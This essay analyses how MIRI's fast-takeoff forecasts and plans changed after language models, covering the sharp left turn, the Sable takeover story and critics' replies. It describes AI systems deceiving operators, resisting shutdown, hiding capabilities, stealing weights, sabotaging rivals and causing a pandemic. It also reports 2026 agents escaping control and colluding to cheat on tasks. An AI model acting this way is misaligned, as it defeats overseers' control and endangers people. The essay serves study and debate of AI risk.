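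Bostrom and Soares come closer to agreeing on human-likeness, but they mean different things by it. Bostrom was talking about the breadth of what transformers can learn, and Soares about the text they learn from. Yudkowsky conceded that AI was spending a long time near human level, but neither Bostrom nor Soares was describing that. In 2023, Byrnes reported little usefulness from AI that was not yet fully general. He only later came to regard coding agents as an important development.

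Their main shared habit was thinking about the finished system. Yudkowsky told Patel that he had neglected the stage when an AI has only some capabilities. Byrnes had compared language models with the best possible algorithm before asking whether something worse might be enough. Bostrom, in his answer about *Her*, went straight from an AI that talks well to one that does every professional's job. These mistakes all concern the intermediate stages of AI development, so each man could correct his own without changing his beliefs about the final outcome.

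That helps explain why none of them gave up fast takeoff, though Bostrom now gives it less weight. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since anyone who abandoned the idea because of language models would no longer be listed as a proponent. Byrnes reports that most AI safety researchers now regard the old scenario as somewhere between extremely unlikely and "already falsified", and some of them presumably used to believe it. The proponents also learned from one another, and Yudkowsky's arguments had circulated for years before Bostrom's book appeared.

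One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* noted that anyone who denies that language models refuted the old view can still expect a fast takeoff for mostly the old reasons. That position is consistent, but Byrnes can't count the models' success as evidence for his takeoff, because he expects it to come from an algorithm that nobody has found. Bostrom thinks the models already share much of the brain's generality, so he can count their success as evidence, but he then has to explain why such general systems have improved so gradually.

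## What changed in MIRI's forecasts and plans

MIRI changed its plans several times after GPT-3 and usually explained why. It cited language models as a reason for only one change, its turn from research to public policy in 2023. Their influence was partly indirect, because ChatGPT changed the public conversation about AI, which gave MIRI more hope in governments.

### The research program that failed

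In December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 appeared, MIRI announced that it was moving away from its main line of research. Since 2017 its staff had been looking, mostly in private, for new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work that most excited him avoided gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of parameters by which neural networks learn. He said the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory.

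Soares said the work was going too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be", but he did not mention language models. GPT-3 could have shortened MIRI's estimate, but he gave no date, old or new, so nobody can measure any change. In December 2019, before GPT-3, MIRI had already described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing.

GPT-3 made the project's situation worse, whether or not Soares had this in mind. Every success of gradient descent made it more likely that the first general AI would be a neural network, and left less time to finish an alternative. MIRI did not switch to studying neural networks. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, and they thought their next projects were unlikely to resemble the popular ones. They spent much of the next two years searching for a better plan and writing up their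 views, partly through the conversations with Ngo and Christiano.

### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post that presented "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls it "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke", but most of it was serious. Yudkowsky began by declaring it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. He did not expect humanity to survive, but he suggested that people take satisfaction in improving its chances.

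Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically. If p is the chance that humanity survives, the log odds of survival, in bits, are log₂(p/(1 − p)), and the dignity of an action is the number of bits it adds. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Ten bits would raise p from 0.1% to about 50%. On this scale, people have a reason to keep working even when each improvement rounds to zero as a percentage.

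Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism had more to do with people and institutions than with the speed of AI. MIRI had not solved alignment. He expected research into the inner workings of neural networks to produce, at best, a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its makers, and managers with competitors close behind them to go ahead anyway. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He did not cite GPT-3 or any other language model as a reason.

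Bensinger later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the post's title was a joke but its pessimism was real. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and its researchers could still choose their own projects. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky had written the post because he and Soares had gradually become gloomier and less sure which actions would help, and had come to put more hope in frank discussion. Yudkowsky was giving a forecast and recommending an attitude, and MIRI did not change its plan because of the post. He advised people to stay realistic so that they could take advantage of a "miracle", meaning a favorable surprise that his model had not predicted.

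### The sharp left turn

A few months later, Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, described how he expected alignment to fail. He called the critical moment a "sharp left turn" and illustrated it with an imaginary company, OpenMind:

1. OpenMind trains AIs in many games and simulated environments. They learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. They also learn to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy.
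2. One system begins to work well far outside its training. It masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats.
3. Its good behavior does not carry over to these new fields. The training that made it accept shutdown stops working, and the AI tries to avoid shutdown, deceiving its operators if that helps.

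Soares thought abilities would carry over because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons share a simple logical structure. He compared this structure to a well that a system slides into. In his view, an AI at the bottom of the well could still have almost any goal, and nothing comparably strong would pull its goal towards what people want. It would also have a reason to resist its earlier training, because staying switched on helps with nearly any goal.

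His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to reproduce. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept acting on the same desires, and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

A commenter replied that AI development will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit one of the differences. The example of humans therefore can't show which proposals will fail. The commenter also questioned whether an AI that thinks accurately must soon pursue goals coherently enough to resist shutdown, even if both abilities have the same underlying structure. The commenter compared this to matter and energy, which are equivalent, although producing a human-sized pile of matter from energy would take far more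 energy than people can generate. Similarly, an AI might become a superhuman scientist long before it pursued goals in the way Soares feared.

Some researchers hold the opposite view, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI and how much it will act on its own. This distinction seems useful because if operators can check an AI's behavior in each new field, they can correct it there, whereas evolution could not correct for condom use within a generation. Byrnes was still mostly pessimistic after comparing the two cases.

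### An old expectation in new terms

The first half of the sharp left turn largely restates Yudkowsky's expectation from 2008 that an AI becomes almost fully general once a core is complete. He compared this to a machine that becomes far more powerful when somebody adds the last gear. Soares used a well as his metaphor instead, but he still expected broad ability to come suddenly and one team's system to get far ahead. When people objected that some larger organization would already have a slightly weaker AI, he answered much as Yudkowsky had answered Christiano. He said that humans had sharply bent the curves for things like airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, even though evolution was a continuous process. He then summarized his position without arguing the point further.

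The second half is also older, since MIRI had already used contraception in its technical agenda to show that understanding a goal is different from sharing it. Soares combined the two ideas by predicting that abilities would spread and alignment would fail at the same time. This makes the moment more dangerous, because people can infer little from good behavior beforehand about what will follow.

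Soares also said that the sharp left turn did not require self-improvement. An AI could make the turn by rewriting itself, but humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky had already conceded that scaling might take AI a long way without self-improvement, so Soares's version fits what deep learning had shown by then. Soares did not attribute the change to language models, and his argument from human evolution could have been made before they existed.

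Soares discussed GPT in the post mainly as something that should not change anyone's mind. In the footnotes, he wrote that a model's ability to answer moral questions was "not much evidence either way" about the difficulty of alignment. He expected systems to improve on such tests before the turn and give people a false sense of security. Predicting this in advance was fairer than explaining it away later. But he admitted that skeptics would probably stay skeptical until it was too late, because he thought people had already seen most of the evidence they would get.

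Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn. He did not specify the thresholds, saying only that he hoped to recognize them, and he did not say whether a turn would take hours or a year. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the agents of 2026, which do long and skilled technical work, have passed a point where he would have expected a turn.

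### From alignment research to a worldwide halt

In TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He had refused to sign a recent open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because he thought it asked for too little. Under his proposal, countries would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit how much computing power anybody could use to train a model, lowering the limit as training methods became more efficient.

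The article became notorious for a sentence about being willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Yudkowsky added two days later that he had meant conventional weapons and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wrote that allied countries should be willing to strike even if the targeted country threatened nuclear retaliation.

Yudkowsky mentioned GPT-4 several times in the article, and quoted an email in which his partner described seeing it "blow away those standardized tests." But he based his argument for a ban on the state of alignment research. The field of AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. He also argued that people would have to succeed on the first critical try. That same month he told Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected,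 but he did not give this as a reason for the ban in the article.

He said he was now appealing to the public because friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard that AI might cause extinction, often responded that perhaps nobody should build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", but he wrote in the same addendum that he still did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and still expected everyone to die. He had spent twenty years looking for other options because he doubted that this one was available.

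He had argued a year earlier that if one laboratory stops voluntarily, another goes ahead. The article also answered this difficulty, since a ban that governments enforce everywhere would stop every laboratory. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained how MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023. It would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

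Here MIRI did give language models as a reason. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were "more impressive than some of us expected". Some staff now found it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. This is MIRI's version of Yudkowsky's concession about scaling, though Bourgon did not say how many staff had changed their minds or by how much. MIRI took the surprise as bad news. If dangerous AI needs fewer new ideas, it may come sooner, and its makers may understand it less.

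Bourgon's other reasons were that the public and policymakers had listened more readily than MIRI expected, that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken out, and that the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon wrote in his statement to the Senate that language models had made AI "much more general". Lawmakers could see this for themselves, which they could not have done if AI had become general only with the first dangerous system.

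MIRI's new hope for policy therefore depended on weak AI systems coming first and giving governments time to respond. Slow-takeoff proponents had long predicted this, and a fast takeoff was supposed to rule it out. Bourgon credited developments such as the release of ChatGPT with changing which ideas about AI people were willing to discuss. He did not conclude that slow-takeoff proponents had been right, and MIRI could reply that time to respond helps only if governments use it. He still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, although every other plan he knew of seemed less likely to work.

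Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change. She wrote in a footnote that research was the organization's greater advantage in the medium and long term, and that stronger technical evidence would persuade government scientists and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, had come to think that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before it tried to align AI.

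### MIRI's position in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's policy position then hardened. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. The 2025 book made the same demand. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes the book's central claim, which concerns superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI still held that human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues made this claim without specifying how many months or years "quickly" meant, so it could cover either the old scenario or a considerably slower one.

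In June 2026, MIRI still described its work since 2024 as warning people about frontier AI and "the need for a global halt" in a newsletter introducing its new AI news channel (*Announcing*, 2026). MIRI also compiled Chinese government statements supporting international cooperation on AI, presumably because a halt would fail without China.

By September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares could compare their book with a year of new events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that automated hours-long programming tasks and an Anthropic model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a national government. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

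These events support MIRI's warning that developers cannot reliably control what they build. They fit less well with the story of OpenMind, in which AI behaves reassuringly until it is capable enough to threaten the world. The agents of 2026 organized in secret over the summer, and the public did not learn how serious the incidents were until August, but people found out before the agents could threaten the world. This does not refute the sharp left turn, because a more dangerous system might hide its intentions better, but developers had a kind of warning that OpenMind did not.

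MIRI used that warning in an autumn post titled "Meeting the moment". It wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing the incidents, a resignation from Anthropic, and calls from AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. The mathematical results of 2026 challenged MIRI's forecasts less. Yudkowsky had told Ngo in 2021 that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, so a proof alone did not require him to change his view of takeoff.

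### How far the forecasts moved

| | Earlier position | Later position | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further advances needed for dangerous AI | No figure | Few or none now more plausible (2023) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Time until general AI | "Short", no figure | Median of 9 years (2023) | None given separately |
| MIRI's main research program | Steady but disappointing (2019) | "Largely failed" (2020) | Slow progress |
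| Best hope for survival | A technical solution | Government action (2023) | Public response, and less hope in technical work |
| Yudkowsky's estimate of survival | Around 50%, undated | Close to 0% (2022) | Failures of research and coordination |

The nine-year figure comes from a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the fall of 2023. The mean was 14.6 years, and one person answered 52. Bourgon wrote that general AI no longer seemed likely to be more than, say, 30 years away, which implies that timelines had shortened at some point. But he gave no earlier poll, so neither the size of the change nor GPT-4's part in it can be measured.

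Yudkowsky's estimates of the chance of catastrophe are also hard to compare. In the 2022 post, he recalled a time when survival had seemed about 50% likely. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. If that is treated as a 0.5% chance of survival, his estimate would have fallen by between seven and eight bits on the scale he used for dignity. Neither figure has a date, so most of the fall could have come before GPT-3.

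The evidence that the pessimism came first is better for Soares. In 2014 he reportedly gave humanity only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger recalled that Soares became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the people involved had seemed cooperative and well informed, then gloomier again when politics got worse and he lost confidence in some of them. Others at MIRI were less certain of disaster. When Bensinger surveyed the staff in 2021, only five researchers answered, and they put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

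Before MIRI campaigned for a treaty, it already believed that somebody had to stop dangerous AI everywhere. In 2022 Soares still recommended giving the first general AI a simple, limited goal that would end the period of danger, and leaving larger decisions for later. By 2023 MIRI wanted governments to stop dangerous AI instead, because it had lost hope that anyone would learn to align a general AI in time. Longer timelines would not necessarily have changed this. Yudkowsky thought alignment could take thirty years or more, and the typical MIRI researcher expected general AI in nine. Even if general AI took twice that long to arrive, a thirty-year alignment effort would finish more than a decade too late.

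## The takeoff story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares devoted Part Two of their 2025 book to a story about how AI might kill everyone. In the story, an AI gains a decisive lead in one night but then takes about three years to become superintelligent. MIRI staff call this a slow takeoff. Critics think the first night is as abrupt as anything in MIRI's older work.

### The first night and the three years after it

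The story is set in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable three features that earlier models lack. It has a long-term memory somewhat like a person's, so it can remember what it learns. It reasons mostly in vectors of 16,384 numbers instead of in words. It also performs better the more machines it runs on, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law. The book compares this to 200,000 brains that share memories, rather than 200,000 people talking to each other, in a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video version of the story.

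Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable produces 100 vectors a second on each GPU, or about 1.15 trillion in total. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need more than 14,000 years to think that many words.

Sable assigns about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its thinking. Galvanic's oversight fails during the night. Sable concludes that it could accomplish more without the company's constraints, and it influences its own later training so that future copies will follow its plan. It proves a few modest theorems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but doesn't because that would attract attention. The engineers are pleased in the morning. They train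 the model further and release it to corporate customers days later.

The copies begin to work together on the customers' networks. They steal Sable's weights, the eight terabytes of numbers that make up the model, and get hold of 2,000 GPUs, where one unmonitored copy directs the rest. Sable secretly replaces Galvanic's smaller public model, Sable-mini, with a version of its own design. For two months, the copies of Sable-mini earn money, commit fraud, befriend isolated people and influence lobbyists. Over the next three months, Sable comes to worry mostly about rival AIs. It sabotages the companies building them, but it can't reach some military laboratories.

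Sable causes a pandemic that gives people cancer, in order to weaken their control without losing the workers who keep its machines running. Humanity comes to depend on Sable-mini for treatment. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population has died, and the shortage of workers has ended resistance to automation. The cancers return a year later, and robots replace the people who die. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It quickly becomes a superintelligence, develops nanotechnology in about a week, and converts the Earth into computers, factories and space probes.

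### Why Sable stalls

Sable tries to improve itself soon after it escapes, but it can't do so safely. Further training by gradient descent would change its goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand while keeping them. Sable faces the same alignment problem as its makers, so unlike the self-improving AI of the 2008 debate, it has a reason to hold back from improving itself.

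A real AI might not hold back from improving itself. One LessWrong commenter expected saner AIs to notice that self-improvement is dangerous until they have solved alignment. Another doubted that AIs would be coherent enough, or sufficiently in control, to hold back, and could easily imagine an AI built to optimize AI designs without knowing that it was working on its own. People in the story also keep improving Sable's relatives. During the pandemic, researchers need only a week to halve the time Sable-mini takes for each patient. The long stall is therefore mostly the writers' choice, as they have said.

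In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. They also considered it entirely plausible that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have taken the story straight from the opening of its first chapter to the superintelligence of its last. But they thought a fictional scenario would feel less plausible if it moved too quickly.

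Yudkowsky and Soares gave two examples of real leaps, the news of the atomic bomb in August 1945 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Both are better examples of public surprise than of sudden progress. A very large project had worked on the bomb in secret for years, and GPT-3 had been available for two years when ChatGPT appeared. A fast takeoff in the usual sense would also surprise the people building the AI.

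Max Harms, who works at MIRI, gave another reason for the design. He said the authors deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much, and that doesn't become vastly superintelligent until people have lost control, to show that their main argument doesn't depend on major self-improvement or on vast superintelligence before that point. Nanotechnology also plays no part in the takeover. Bensinger explained the stall in the same way. He expects new feedback loops to speed up AI progress in reality, but in the story they don't do so while humanity is losing control.

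In a coda to Part Two, Yudkowsky and Soares call the story's details illustrations and present only the ending as a prediction. They leave the timing open, and their remarks on the website show that they consider a much faster course just as possible, so the slow story isn't a concession about speed. It shows which parts of the old picture they thought they could do without, but not which parts they had stopped believing.

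### o3 and the sixteen-hour run

Bensinger called Part Two "a soft takeoff scenario" in a 2025 reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had criticized the book for neglecting the period between human-level AI and strong superintelligence. Bensinger said that the story's AI, Sable, stalls at around human level. He also said that Sable's 16-hour run and its ability to do qualitatively better on new tasks were based on the behavior of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had recently finished the ARC-AGI test when the authors began writing that part.

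The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored about 5%. In December 2024 Chollet announced that o3 had scored 75.7% within a limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

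The o3 result resembles Sable's night because it was a very large step for one line of models and because spending more computing power on the answers helped. But the extra computing power only cut o3's failures roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, and OpenAI had also trained the model on many of the test's public examples. Sable gets far more from its extra chips, and its gains extend from mathematics to planning an escape. The o3 result is good evidence that a model can suddenly master a test its predecessors failed, but weak evidence that the same step would let it outwit its developers.

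Bensinger thought everyone could agree that AI regularly advances by steps of about this size, and that from a certain point of view the steps add up to relatively smooth curves. He claimed that an ordinary step might be enough for a disaster, so the story doesn't depend on a break in the trend.

### Compared with the scenarios of 2008 and 2022

Between the debate with Hanson and the book, Yudkowsky published another takeover scenario in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In the first, he recalls that AlphaZero passed all of humanity's knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, and concludes that general AI will not stop at human ability or learn at human speed. In the scenario, an AI with internet access gets unwitting people to make the first components of a molecular factory, which builds machines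 that spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound because a more intelligent mind would presumably think of something better.

| | 2008 debate | *AGI Ruin* (2022) | Sable (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the jump | The AI rewrites its own algorithms | Training takes the AI past human level, probably with sharp gains | Memory, reasoning in vectors and parallel scaling |
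| Duration | Hours or weeks, though the argument allowed two years | No figure for the rise; the final attack is almost instant | One night for the jump, months of expansion, three years to superintelligence |
| Self-improvement | Drives the takeoff | Small part in the argument | Fails at first, succeeds after humanity has lost |
| Leading systems | One | One project first, five more within two years | One AI in many copies, which sabotages its rivals |
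| Means of takeover | Molecular nanotechnology | Molecular nanotechnology | Theft, fraud, manipulation and a pandemic |

In the book's 2025 story, a large company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable by using an enormous number of chips and adding a few new techniques to existing methods. In earlier takeoff stories, a small team with a deep insight built the AI, which gained its lead through self-improvement and used nanotechnology as its weapon. Sable does neither. The change in how the AI is built fits Yudkowsky's admission that scaling had gone further than he expected.

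In the book's story, a single AI, Sable, still gets ahead, keeps its improvements to itself and faces no rival that affects the outcome. Most of the objection to a local takeoff that Hanson raised in his debate with Yudkowsky would therefore apply to it. Bensinger describes the story as a soft takeoff, which doesn't address this. Harms sees no reason why several AIs could not take off roughly in parallel, and notes that the book discusses this elsewhere, but the story doesn't depict it.

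The book's main addition is the AI's dependence on people. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI uses nanotechnology to free itself from human industry before it attacks. Sable can't do that, so it needs human workers, power stations and chip factories until robots can replace them. This dependence accounts for most of the three years. Critics who doubt that an AI could develop nanotechnology quickly therefore have less to object to in the takeover, although Sable still has to succeed at biology, persuasion and secrecy.

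### Whether the story is gradual

Clara Collier's review criticized the book for saying too little about an intelligence explosion. After Harms replied, she withdrew part of that criticism and agreed that she had worded it too strongly. But she maintained that the book's argument makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first general AI and earlier systems. In her reading, Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and she quoted the book's line "A new sort of mind begins to think" about the start of the run.

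A LessWrong commenter thought Collier had misread the story. Sable tries solutions to a problem until one works, just as earlier models did, but is better at it. The book mentions real models that had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. The commenter also pointed out that the engineers had made Sable reason in vectors, and that the story contains three technical advances, not the one Collier had named. Someone describing the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could probably name about three advances with similarly large effects. The commenter guessed that, given current trends, Sable's world would be at about the 80th percentile of strangeness.

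Collier answered that no existing AI can deliberately steer its own training to become a better reasoner, and that the book mentions no earlier model in its fictional world that could. The commenter granted that doing this successfully was a new ability. Without it, Sable could not have passed its plan on to later copies as the story describes.

Collier also saw a dilemma in the book's story. If Sable only does more of what earlier models did, then what people learned from those models should help to contain it. If those lessons are useless, something important must have changed. The commenter replied that safeguards had often failed to carry over even between ordinary situations. For example, companies trained models in English to refuse dangerous requests, and users got around the training in Portuguese. This weakens the dilemma, because a safeguard can fail suddenly even when the AI's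 ability has grown smoothly. But Collier is right that such examples don't show that every safeguard must fail, and she pointed to many that had worked.

Another commenter made a stronger case that the story is discontinuous, based on what it leaves out. Galvanic is impressed by a few modest theorems while it owns an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unless earlier models had been hiding more and more of their ability, Sable must have jumped far beyond them. The company runs no serious tests before release. AI has apparently changed the world very little by then, although the whole night uses only 3.2 million GPU-hours, or $6 million to $13 million at the commenter's price of $2 to $4 an hour. If AI could do mathematics this good at that price, it should already be useful for all kinds of work.

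The same commenter expected developers to find a poor version of parallel scaling first and improve it before using it at full scale. The commenter roughly estimated that the Sable story is among the 15% most discontinuous outcomes. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research step by step, was among the top 35%.

Their opponent replied that every smooth curve in AI is made up of separate steps. Companies commonly scale up a new technique by a factor of two or more once it works, and now and then one of these steps will improve an AI more than its safeguards. The story also has no date, so if it takes place ten years from now, after a decade of exponential growth, a big step could still fit the trend.

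Without a date or any scores for Sable's predecessors, nobody can measure how far Sable departs from a trend. AI in Context retold the story without some of the novelties. In its version, Sable reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies, and has no hidden proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the book, however, a very large gap opens in one night between what Galvanic knows and what Sable can do. Collier's description fits that night, and Bensinger's fits the three years that follow. Those years are only partly a slow takeoff in the usual sense, because weaker systems don't transform the world before Sable escapes.

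### The Riemann hypothesis

Bensinger also guessed what might follow o3's result, writing that the Riemann hypothesis looked like "a good guess for tomorrow’s version of ARC-AGI". The hypothesis implies tight limits on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the expected number. AI helped to prove it about a year after he wrote this.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code,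 and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error.

The work went very differently from Sable's night. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". At one point the argument chains together many copies of a construction to study a weighted count of the primes up to X. Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends about six weeks later, on 16 November.

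In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stressed the human contribution and argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone. An earlier attempt lends this some support, since Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and Claude failed, though it produced a smaller new result. But a longer or better-equipped attempt might have succeeded, and Alpöge himself gives Claude much of the credit for the final stage.

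The proof makes the level of mathematical ability in the story look realistic. It doesn't show that a model can reach that level in one unattended night, or that this ability comes with the skill and desire to escape. AI's abilities are so uneven that success in mathematics is a poor guide to the others. In the story, Sable keeps its discoveries to itself and hides what it can do, but Claude's part in the proof became public at once, and the starting point of Alpöge's timeline suggests that progress passed between rival laboratories. The checkers established that the theorem is true, but not what goals the model had.

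The proof came earlier than expected. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected it around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He cautions that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so informed people probably expected it somewhat sooner. The missed forecast shows that people were unprepared, but showing a discontinuity would also require evidence that the proof was well above the trend in what AI could do.

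Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. He called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. This is compatible with his remark to Ngo that such a proof could come before the world ended, since a warning has to come before the disaster.

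*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same event. Snider agrees that AI research will soon benefit, but argues that superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world, and that this order is lucky for safety. He adds that the sharp left turn has not happened. In the Sable story, Sable gains mathematical ability and the ability to escape on the same night, so the order in which real abilities appear matters. But that order was less clear-cut than Snider suggests, because agents had escaped control inside OpenAI and hacked other companies months before the proof.

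Yudkowsky's main worry was that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including the work of making better AI. He and Soares had kept this feedback loop, the one from 2008, out of Sable's story until after humanity lost. If he is right about the methods, the proof is better evidence for the faster takeoff they chose not to depict than for the one they wrote.

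## Whether the case for catastrophe needs a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares have maintained through all their concessions that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think this would happen even if AI improved gradually. Critics reply that gradual progress would let people learn from weaker systems first, so anyone who stops expecting a fast takeoff should also become less sure of catastrophe.

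Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), quotes another reviewer's summary of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has five main steps. First, AI can far surpass people and eventually will. Second, developers grow AI through training without understanding the result, so they can't choose its values. Third, training for general competence gives the AI goals of its own. Fourth, almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power and remove people who might switch it off. Fifth, people have only one chance to get its values right, because a failure would be fatal. Harms argues that the first four steps hold at any speed, which leaves only the fifth as a step that might depend on a fast takeoff.

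### Collier's objection

Collier attacks the fifth step. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The book claims that a superintelligence will kill everyone and that no current plan can prevent it, which is much stronger than saying that it might.
2. The book supports this by arguing that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", and that engineers almost never solve a hard problem without learning from their failures.
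3. People will have weaker AIs to learn from, so having one shot guarantees failure only if those AIs teach them too little.
4. Weaker AIs teach too little only if the superintelligence is radically different from them.
5. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast progress, the systems will be similar enough for the lessons to carry over.

She concludes that the book needs a radical discontinuity, yet it gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction and doesn't defend it.

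The fourth premise is the weakest. People could also learn too little because the problem is very hard, or because they don't use the time they have. The fifth is doubtful too, since small differences add up. Suppose 90% of what researchers know about one generation of AI still holds for the next. After ten generations, only about 35% (0.9^10) of the original knowledge would still hold, even though every step was smooth. Researchers can replace what they lose by studying each generation before the next one arrives, but only if the generations come slowly enough.

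In her answer to Harms on LessWrong, Collier said she thought there was a strong argument that gradual progress might keep people safe, though not that it definitely would. She thought this was enough to defeat a claim of inevitable doom. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, because nobody can know how good alignment research will be by the time someone builds one. The two were closer than their essays suggested, since Harms still thought the book showed that building a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, and Collier had said from the start that she would accept that the risk was unacceptably high.

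### MacAskill and the help of weaker AIs

Will MacAskill made a related objection in his short review of the book. He thought the crucial period would be between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, because people would get a much better idea then of what the first superintelligent systems would be like and could use enormous amounts of AI labor to work on alignment.

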